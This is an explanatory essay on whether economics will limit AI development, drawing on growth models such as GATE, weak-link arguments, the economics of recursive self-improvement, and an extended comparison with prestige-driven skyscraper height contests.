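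Competition discourages longer pauses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slower pace of development, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the fear of falling behind. Governments have gone further in restricting who can buy chips. American export rules forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese firms, though those firms can still rent some of the same computing power remotely. For Chinese developers, these rules may be a tighter limit than money.

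### What slower spending would do to AI

If computing has driven most of the progress in AI, a slowdown in spending should slow gains in capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observed that time horizons and computing had both grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, computing improves AI directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They concluded that the growth rate of the time horizon should be proportional to the growth rate of computing.

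For example, suppose that the time horizon doubles every seven months while computing power quadruples each year. If computing power only doubles each year, it grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon doubles every 14 months. Going from tasks that take a person two working days to ones that take a working month would then take about four years instead of two.

The delays are longer for more distant goals. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. OpenAI's plans have changed since it made such projections, so the seven-year figure matters less than the method. But the method relies on a short period when computing and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to tell how well algorithms would improve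 without more computing.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argued that developers can't sustain the current growth in computing power used for training beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, computing power would then grow mainly through better chips, and repeating the increase of the 2020s would take until about 2050. He also expected developers to run out of new human text around the time growth slows.

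According to Epoch AI, a developer whose total computing grows more slowly might keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of that computing. That would leave less for experiments or for customers, whose payments persuade investors to fund the next expansion.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast would be too pessimistic if AI systems became good enough at research to improve algorithms quickly without much more computing, which their model rules out. Nesov's date would also change if revenue grew fast enough to justify spending several per cent of world output on AI.

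## Could AI enlarge the economy that pays for it?

An AI system that could do much of the world's work might raise the world's income, and part of the increase could pay for a better system. The economic limit on AI development would then rise as developers approached it. Forecasts of a spending slowdown usually leave out this possibility, because they assume that the world economy will keep growing at its usual pace. That assumption is reasonable for skyscrapers, since one more tower hardly changes its city's income, but it may not hold for AI.

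This feedback would have to be very strong to keep AI spending growing at its current rate. If AI received a fixed share of world output, doubling that output would double the money available, but spending that grows 70% a year doubles in 16 months. The whole economy would have to grow 70% a year to sustain that rate at a fixed share. Weaker feedback could still raise the limit on spending, but it would not prevent a slowdown.

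### How GATE links AI to income

Epoch AI simulated the feedback in *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), an economic model with three connected parts.

The first part turns money into effective computing. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. Unlike better hardware, better software improves every chip already in use. Doubling investment less than doubles effective computing, because research has diminishing returns and buying chips in a hurry raises their cost.

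The second part turns computing into work. More computing for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more computing for running models adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. Between a starting point and full automation, each tenfold increase in computing automates the same additional share of tasks. For example, if AI could do 10% of tasks at the starting point and needed nine tenfold increases to do them all, each increase would automate another 10%.

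The third part combines digital workers with people, machines, buildings and natural resources to produce the world's output. People consume some of this output and invest the rest, partly in more AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time. More investment brings more automation, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

### Why the planner invests so much

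Under the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025). In a later simulation in Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 25 times what Epoch AI expects the world to spend on AI in 2026. Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic and advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions.

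The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do their work. If full automation were worth that much each year, and spending another $10 trillion brought it forward by three months, the gain of $12.5 trillion would exceed the cost. The planner does most of this spending before AI produces much, in anticipation of higher income, so the money has to come from the rest of the economy until AI's contribution is large enough to cover it.

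Such a plan makes sense only if the automation eventually happens. GATE assumes that enough computing will automate any task, and that AI can replace people in physical work without any spending on robots. Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. This change, together with an adjustment for the benefits of research that investors can't capture, reduced the best level of investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

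The planner also counts everyone's gains, while a company counts only what its customers pay. When Potlogea and Ho adjusted only for these uncaptured benefits, the initial investment barely changed. But the adjustment lowers only the apparent return on hardware and software research, not the return on the chips that run AI, so it doesn't show how much a company would invest if rivals drove down the price of its AI's work.

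In a review that Epoch AI published alongside GATE, the economist Ben Golub criticised the model's fixed measure of how far people and AI depend on each other. AI that does routine work today makes experienced workers more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace them. He also thought the model should give more weight to new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones. Other omissions make GATE's projections too cautious. For example, its AI never improves technology outside computing.

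Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower than their model recommends. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that investors may see flaws in the model. Another reason to doubt the model is that, with its default settings, it predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

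GATE still predicts 12% economic growth once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with adjustments for uncaptured benefits, investor uncertainty and workers who cannot change tasks. That would be extraordinary for the world economy, but it could not support 70% yearly growth in AI spending for long.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year and finds three reasons to think it could.

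One argument that it could is that AI would let an economy invest in workers as it now invests in machines. Higher output does not produce more people today, but it could pay for more digital workers, including researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates which imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the workers and machines also doubled output, then doubling workers, machines and research effort together would eventually multiply output by 2.5. Each round of reinvestment would then bring a larger percentage gain, so growth would speed up. Growth would still speed up if shortages of land or energy meant that doubling the workers and machines raised output by only 65%, because any increase above about 60% would be enough once the productivity gain is included.

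Digital workers might also be cheap enough to multiply quickly even if technology stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow more than 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. At the high end, the cost would be $150,000, and explosive growth would be unlikely until hardware got cheaper.

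Finally, automating most tasks within a few years could cause a large one-time jump in output. This would count as explosive growth while it lasted, even if growth later returned to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of natural resources and slow automation of physical work, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On resources, for example, they calculated that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy and build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, because several objections have some force and the models go far beyond any economy observed so far.

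Even that estimate assumes AI can already do nearly all human work, so it gives little reason to think developers could afford to build such a system. GATE deals with this problem by having the planner invest in advance, but real developers have to persuade investors to do so.

### What if AI only gets cheaper?

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might develop from human-level systems (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to systems more capable than large organisations of people (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). They estimate that better hardware and software will cut the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year. If the cost fell fourfold every year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

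Existing AI could therefore spread through the economy even if nobody built a more capable system. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialisation" and expect customers to find AI suppliers interchangeable for much of the work. The economy might gain a great deal while the developers earned little, because they would have to compete on price.

By the same report's figures, effective computing power now grows about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, better chips and training methods could still raise it 4.5-fold a year.

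Genewein and colleagues also doubt that the economic inputs to AI can keep growing through many more orders of magnitude. More advanced systems might need much more computing for each task, which would offset the fall in cost. Some work might also still require people, and that work would hold back the rest of the economy.

### Weak links

The tasks that AI can't do may limit how much richer it makes the world. Economists such as Charles Jones, who reviewed AI's effects on the economy in a 2026 paper, call these tasks weak links. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change. At an elasticity of one half, if the price of one task rises 1% relative to another, its use relative to the other falls by only 0.5%.

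Suppose the economy consists of equally important tasks, and let x be the amount of each task that gets done, starting at 1. With an elasticity of one half, total output is

1 / (the average of 1/x)

If half of all tasks become free and unlimited, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the rest. The average of 1/x is then one half, so output only doubles.

The average speed of a journey follows the same formula. Someone who drives 120 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour takes two hours. If the first half became instantaneous, the trip would take one hour and the average speed would double, but no further improvement to the first half could shorten the trip.

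Output would rise more if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task would have twice as many people, and output would quadruple. The table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas to other shares of tasks, assuming that AI supplies unlimited work on the automated ones.

| Tasks that still need people | Output if nobody changes tasks | Output if workers move |
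|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If the share of world output spent on AI stayed fixed, doubling output would pay for only 16 months of growth in AI spending at the present rate. A hundredfold increase would pay for almost nine years.

These results are very sensitive to the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. If nobody changed tasks, automating half of them would multiply output by 1.8 at the low end and by about 100 at the high end. At GATE's default of about 0.6, output would nearly triple. Erdil and Besiroglu's range comes from studies of how easily firms can replace labour with machines and other capital, so it may not apply to the tasks AI takes over.

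### Who gets the money?

Weak links also affect how people spend their income. The economist William Baumol observed that when some industries become more productive, wages rise in the others too, because employers have to compete for workers. A string quartet still needs four players, so its concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, can direct a growing share of spending to the industries whose productivity improves least.

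The same could happen to AI's revenue. Suppose AI increases the amount of work done in half of all tasks a hundredfold, while the other half stay the same. With an elasticity of one half, total output rises by 98%, but the share of income spent on the automated tasks falls from 50% to about 1%. Total spending on those tasks therefore falls by 96%. Developers could keep prices higher by supplying less of this work, if rivals didn't undercut them.

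The AI market doesn't look like this yet. Demirer and colleagues estimate that price cuts still slightly raise total spending on AI. This may be partly because cheaper AI keeps spreading to tasks that people used to do. That source of new demand will run out once AI does all the tasks it can.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2018) used Baumol's idea to explain how automation can advance while growth stays steady. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the paper shows that growth could remain limited even after nearly complete automation if some essential tasks improve slowly. But growth could accelerate without limit if AI automated research and certain other conditions held.

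### Will people want more of what AI makes?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument that people may not want vastly more of the things AI makes cheap. Someone who has good tax advice gains little from a hundred times as much of it. People may also want some services only from other people. Computers play chess much better than any human, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, but top human players still earn money from tournaments.

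Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such preferences would have to be very strong to stop explosive growth. Even if people insisted on a human for a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were only one third, output could rise eightfold if workers moved to those tasks. Growth would exceed 30% a year if that rise took less than about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5% to 10% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7 are more realistic, which would allow output to rise more than a thousandfold. These shares are their own judgements, and the calculation again assumes unlimited AI work.

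Another reply to Lee is that people who have enough of one thing spend their money on something else. The economies of rich countries kept growing after most of their people had enough food. People might use the savings from cheap AI to buy personalised medicines or films, or goods that nobody has invented yet.

New spending doesn't always go to AI, however. If people spend their savings on seaside houses or live concerts, the money goes to landowners and musicians, and the economy can grow without giving developers much more to spend on AI. The feedback stays strong only if people want new things that AI can help make, or if governments tax the new wealth and spend some of it on AI.

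### Full automation removes the weak links

If AI could eventually do every task, including the physical ones, weak links would limit growth only temporarily. Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to start slowly and then speed up, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and workers can move freely between them, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by about 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it.

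This contradicts the commenter's premise that the value of capability rises slowly. If each tenfold increase in computing automates another 10% of tasks, as in the GATE example, the later increases are worth far more than the early ones. An investor who looked only at the returns from the first few increases might stop much too soon. An investor could also continue for too long. If AI could never do the final 10% of tasks, output would level off at 100 times its starting point, and spending more to extend AI's abilities would bring no further gain from automation.

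The calculation also assumes that there are enough digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time of their review could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce. Full automation would therefore have required far more computing even if the right software had existed. Over time, scarce land, energy or other resources could also replace human labour as the weak links.

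### When AI makes AI research cheaper

AI could also raise the economic limit by making capable systems cheaper to develop, without first making the world richer. If AI systems discover better training methods, developers need less computing to reach a given capability. They can spend the savings on a more capable system, which may find still better methods.

Even if AI sped up algorithmic progress only moderately, developers could need far less new money from customers or investors to keep improving their models. In *Meek Models*, a leading developer's effective computing grows 14-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress assumed there, a developer that never raised its budget could still achieve about 11-fold growth a year.

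Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such progress would keep accelerating with no more human researchers or computing. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements changes when algorithms are already 1% better and AI's capability stays the same;
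- b is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% better;
- c is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.

As an invented example, let a be 0.4, b be 0.5 and c be 0.8. The total is 0.8, so AI makes research faster, but the growth rate still falls because new ideas get harder to find. If c rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. Capability could still level off if better algorithms stopped making AI more capable.

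Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to this threshold using Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. To reach the threshold, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, and a 15% gain to about four times. The feedback is therefore still too weak to sustain an acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has recently been getting stronger.

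Their calculation is rough, and they stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain. They ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. That share would be more useful than the figures companies usually announce.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It later said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting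 four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by as much. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes projects only 1.7 times as fast. Choosing good questions and waiting for experiments then limit the pace. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems may produce ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them, and that nobody can manufacture better chips as fast as they can improve software.

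Experiments also cost money. If they need ever more computing, automating research won't overcome a shortage of funds, because AI systems doing the research will have to wait for chips just as human researchers do. Income from customers could relieve the shortage, but only if AI gets better at work that customers value. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve quickly at tasks specific to AI research while its wider abilities improve slowly. Developers could then make rapid progress in their research without earning much more to pay for it.

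The feedback may also be stronger across the industry than within any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that progress can become self-amplifying when developers share improvements, even if no developer could achieve this alone. It also finds that this can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that growing research difficulty can later end it. Sharing lowers costs for everyone but gives each developer less of an advantage to sell. An estimate based only on what each company can earn from its own discoveries may therefore understate how far the industry's costs could fall.

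## Would anyone build AI past the point of profit?

An economic limit stops only builders who need what they build to pay for itself. Developers of tall buildings sometimes keep adding floors after the extra floors stop covering their cost, because they want a record, a political success or a higher price for the land next door. AI developers have some of the same motives.

### The contest to be tallest

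In the late 1920s, the developers of the Chrysler Building and 40 Wall Street in New York kept revising their plans to build higher than each other. When 40 Wall Street reached 927 feet, two feet more than the Chrysler Building's announced height, its developers thought they had won, but Chrysler's architect had secretly replaced the planned dome with a spire that took his building to 1,048 feet.

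*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Skyscrapers* (Helsley and Strange, 2007) models such contests mathematically. Each developer receives the profit from their own building, and whoever builds the tallest also receives a prize, which might be personal satisfaction or publicity. The retailer F. W. Woolworth told his builder that the publicity from owning the world's tallest building would far outweigh any loss on the building itself.

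In an invented example, developer A has the better site and would make its largest profit, $100 million, from a 60-storey building. Developer B would make its largest profit, $80 million, from 50 storeys. Each developer's profit falls by $0.1 million times the square of the number of storeys above or below its best height. The prize is worth $90 million, and A builds first.

| A's height | B's best reply | A's profit | A's profit plus any prize |
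|---|---|---|---|
| 60 storeys | 61 storeys, and wins | $100m | $100m |
| 70 storeys | 71 storeys, and wins | $90m | $90m |
| 80 storeys | 50 storeys, and concedes | $60m | $150m |
| 90 storeys | 50 storeys, and concedes | $10m | $100m |

A builds 80 storeys, because B would have to lose more than $90 million of profit to beat that. A wins the prize but gives up $40 million of profit to do so. If B's site were as good as A's, A would have to build 90 storeys to deter B and would end up no better off than without a contest. Doubling the prize would raise the height at which B stops competing from 80 storeys to only 92, because each extra storey loses more money than the one before.

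If the developers choose at the same time, neither knows how high to build, and the loser has also paid for a building that is too tall. Helsley and Strange compare this to an auction in which every bidder pays. With two equally good sites in the example, each developer builds 80 storeys on average, and the taller building averages 84. With five developers, each is less likely to win and the average falls to 70, but the tallest building still averages 81. In both cases, the developers together expect to lose $90 million of profit, exactly the value of the prize. Rational rivals can therefore waste a lot of money, but on average no more than they think the prize is worth.

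### How much height does prestige add?

Builders can add part of a record height cheaply. The Empire State Building's developers added a mooring mast for airships, which raised the tower from 1,050 to 1,250 feet. The mast made the building 19% taller and cost a little over $750,000, about 3% of the construction bill. AI developers can similarly set a record by running an existing model at an expensive setting, as OpenAI did when it spent about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI.

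In 2013 the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which ranks the world's skyscrapers, introduced the term "vanity height" for the distance between a building's highest usable floor and its top. The Burj Khalifa is 828 metres tall, but its highest usable floor is at 585 metres, so 29% of its height is vanity height. That floor is only about two metres higher than the Shanghai Tower's highest usable floor.

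Barr (2019) uses a broader term, "symbolic height", for everything a developer builds above the economic height. He thinks the occupied part matters more than the spire, which uses few resources and may help sell the building. He also lists reasons for symbolic height other than a developer's ego. A politician may want to look effective, for example, and a city may want to attract tourists or foreign investors.

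*Skyscraper Height* (Barr, 2008) studied 458 Manhattan skyscrapers completed between 1895 and 2004 to measure the effect of status on their height. Barr could not get each building's costs and income, so he used figures such as interest rates, the price of materials and office employment instead. He found that developers added about a foot to their own buildings for every foot that the average height of existing skyscrapers rose. He estimated that by the end of the century, the wish to stand out was adding about 15 floors to a typical skyscraper. That estimate may be too high, because new buildings might also have followed the average due to improvements in construction that his figures missed.

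Extreme overbuilding still seems to be rare, since the height of the second-tallest building in most cities is a good guide to the height of the tallest. Ahlfeldt and Barr compared the two across 315 cities and found that the second-tallest predicted the third-tallest even more closely.

Helsley and Strange reached a different conclusion by measuring the gap between the two tallest buildings in each of the twenty largest American cities. The gap averaged 27 metres, or about 11% of the taller building's height, which they thought was too much for differences between sites to explain. The two findings are compatible, because the second-tallest building would still be an excellent predictor if the tallest were always higher by the same percentage. The test would also fail to detect a contest in which several developers in the same city all built too high. Together, the studies suggest that prestige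 commonly adds some height but rarely a great deal.

### Losing money on the tower but gaining on the land

A reply to the Hacker News comment defended a Saudi tower as a way to raise the price of nearby land. The tower, now called the Jeddah Tower, is still unfinished. The chief executive of Kingdom Holding, the company of the prince behind the project, described it similarly, calling it "the flagship asset of our land portfolio" in Zawya's *Kingdom Holding says Jeddah Tower structure reaches 74th level* (2025).

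The Siasat Daily's *Jeddah Tower reaches 430m in race to become world's tallest* reports that the developer signed a contract worth nearly $1.92 billion to restart construction, and that the surrounding development covers 57 million square feet. If the owners could sell all that land, a price increase of about $34 per square foot would cover the contract. The required increase must be higher, because they can't sell the roads and part of any increase would have happened without the tower. Even so, a modest gain on a lot of land can pay for a very expensive building.

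The same project shows how unreliable such gains are. Construction began in 2013, stopped for about seven years because of financial constraints, changes of contractor and the pandemic, and resumed in January 2025. By late October 2026 the tower had reached 121 floors and 484 metres (Kim, 2026, *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone*). Builders were adding four floors a month and expected to pass 500 metres, the halfway mark, around Thanksgiving, but on 1 December TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026) still described that milestone as upcoming.

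The architects say completion in August 2028 is "nominally" on track. At four floors, or 16 metres, a month, the remaining 516 metres would take until mid-2029, so to meet that date the builders must speed up or raise the spire faster than the floors. The highest floor will be at about 630 metres, and the 37% of the planned height above it will be unusable.

A landowner who builds for these reasons is still seeking profit, but counts it over a wider area. The stopping rule for an AI developer can include such gains. If ΔG is the extra profit that a more capable model brings to the developer's other businesses, the next step pays as long as

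n × (Δv − Δr) + ΔG > ΔT

Gains on other products therefore raise the economic limit without removing it. Barr argues similarly that a building must earn enough from its economic height to pay for the height added for prestige, or at least to keep its developer from going bankrupt.

### AI developers' other businesses

The companies most like the Saudi landowner are those that sell computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers that rent their computers. If a better model attracts more customers, the cloud company collects rent on the computing those customers use, even when the developer makes no profit. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and related goods show how large this business could be.

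These gains depend on the AI developer more than land values depend on a tower. A plot in Jeddah has some value without a skyscraper beside it, but a data centre built for Anthropic needs another tenant if Anthropic stops paying. A supplier that invests in its own customer may also be paying for part of its own sales. It can fund a few years of losses in the hope of later rent, but it gains nothing overall if the customer never earns enough to pay the rent itself.

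Advertising gives Google and Meta another reason to improve their models. AI helps them choose which advertisements people see, so they can earn a return on better models even if nobody pays to use them. OpenAI has less to gain so far. Even at their late-November rate, its advertising sales would cover only about 7% of its third-quarter operating loss.

Easy credit can also push a builder past the point of profit, as Barr notes, because lenders bear part of the loss. Suppose a $100 billion project has a 30% chance of returning $250 billion and otherwise returns nothing. It loses $25 billion on average. But a developer who puts in $10 billion and borrows the rest at no interest gains $38 billion on average, while the lenders lose $63 billion. Lenders who understood the odds would refuse to lend or charge much higher interest. The lenders who relied on Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's debt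 seem to have been cautious, but Broadcom then has to judge the risk correctly.

### Is there a race?

AI developers try to outdo each other, but recent models have not led for long. The Empire State Building was the world's tallest for about 40 years, and Ahlfeldt and Barr put the median for record-holding buildings at six years. Since GPT-4 lost the lead, AI models have typically held it for about seven weeks. No developer has built a model so good that the others gave up, so the competition looks more like Helsley and Strange's game in which everyone builds at once.

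A seven-week lead is worth something in sales and publicity, but probably not hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers may be racing for something more valuable. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought building too slowly and missing the arrival of superintelligence was a greater risk.

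This can be a reasonable commercial bet. Spending $200 billion for a 10% chance of winning something worth more than $2 trillion makes money on average, even though it will probably lose money. If Zuckerberg's estimate of the prize is right, Meta is still within its economic limit. If he is too optimistic, Meta could go past that limit while trying to make a profit. Nobody knows what the prize is worth, so outsiders can't easily tell which is true. The skyscraper contest model avoids this difficulty by assuming that both developers know v.

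### Founders and governments

Some people want to build advanced AI regardless of what it earns. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to develop AI that would benefit humanity. Sam Altman said at Stanford in 2024 that he didn't care whether the company spent $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it was on course to create much more value for society and could find a way to pay its bills.

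His second condition gives investors influence, because OpenAI spends about twice as much as it earns and relies on their money. They may not share Altman's aims. A founder who controls a profitable company, however, can use its profits to fund projects that outside investors would reject. Non-commercial aims can also lead a developer to hold back a profitable product, as OpenAI may have done when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety.

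Governments can buy things that will never earn a profit, and national security gives them a reason to want the most capable AI. Their direct purchases have been small compared with private spending. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026.

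A government that treated AI as a national project could spend far more. The Apollo programme took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be roughly $125 billion. That is about a sixth of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so a programme on that scale would add to private spending rather than replace it. Replacing it would require something closer to a war effort. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted more than a third of its output to the war.

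### How far could these motives carry spending?

In the earlier example of a developer with 100 million users, the most profitable model cost $1 billion to train, and running a model was free. Each doubling of capability quadrupled the training cost and raised income by 41%. The last column gives the smallest prize that would make each model as attractive as the most profitable one.

| Capability | Training cost | Income | Profit | Prize needed |
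|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1bn | $4bn | $3bn | – |
| 2 | $4bn | $5.7bn | $1.7bn | $1.3bn |
| 4 | $16bn | $8bn | −$8bn | $11bn |
| 8 | $64bn | $11.3bn | −$53bn | $56bn |
| 16 | $256bn | $16bn | −$240bn | $243bn |

A developer can afford to go one step too far, since the model with a capability of 2 still makes a profit. Beyond a capability of 4, each further doubling requires a prize more than four times as large as the one before.

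With the cost and rent elasticities used earlier, doubling an office tower's height from 63 storeys to 126 cuts the profit by about half, slightly more than the first doubling does in the AI case. But a developer who wants the height record needs much less than a doubling. The Jeddah Tower will be about 21% taller than the Burj Khalifa and may then hold the record for years, whereas an AI developer who wants to stay in front must pay for a much larger training run every year.

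Suppose a rich patron pays for one frontier training run a year without expecting any return. The first costs $500 million, and the cost grows 3.5-fold each year, as it has recently. A fortune of $50 billion would cover four runs, totaling about $30 billion, but not the fifth, which would cost another $75 billion. A fortune of $200 billion would buy only one more year at the frontier.

The patron could still finance slower progress, because a fixed budget buys more effective computing every year. Non-commercial money is therefore better suited to reaching a given capability eventually than to keeping up with developers whose spending grows rapidly.

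### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026 some heads of AI laboratories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked for the opposite of a race.

Helsley and Strange's game shows why rivals might want this even if they cared only about money. The two developers with equally good sites build at the same time and expect $100 million each, the same as if there were no prize. If both agreed to stay at about 60 storeys and tossed a coin for the title, each could expect $145 million. But either could break the agreement by adding a floor, which would cost only $0.1 million and win the whole $90 million prize. The agreement would hold only if the developers could check each other's plans and punish cheating.

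The same incentive may explain why Anthropic seems unwilling to slow down alone. But the skyscraper game does not show that money was the reason for the calls for a slowdown. It leaves out the harm that a dangerous AI system could do to people who have no stake in any developer. A company near the front might also favour a slowdown because it would make the leaders harder to catch. Whatever the motive, a developer that asks for an agreed slowdown presumably expects development to continue otherwise, so the request is evidence that AI has not reached its economic limit.

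A rule could replace the agreement, but its effect would depend on whom it covered. In *Skyscrapers and Skylines*, Barr (2013) studied New York and Chicago between 1885 and 2007 and found that developers in each city built higher when those in the other did. Height regulations kept buildings shorter in the city that adopted them, but developers in the other city responded by building taller.
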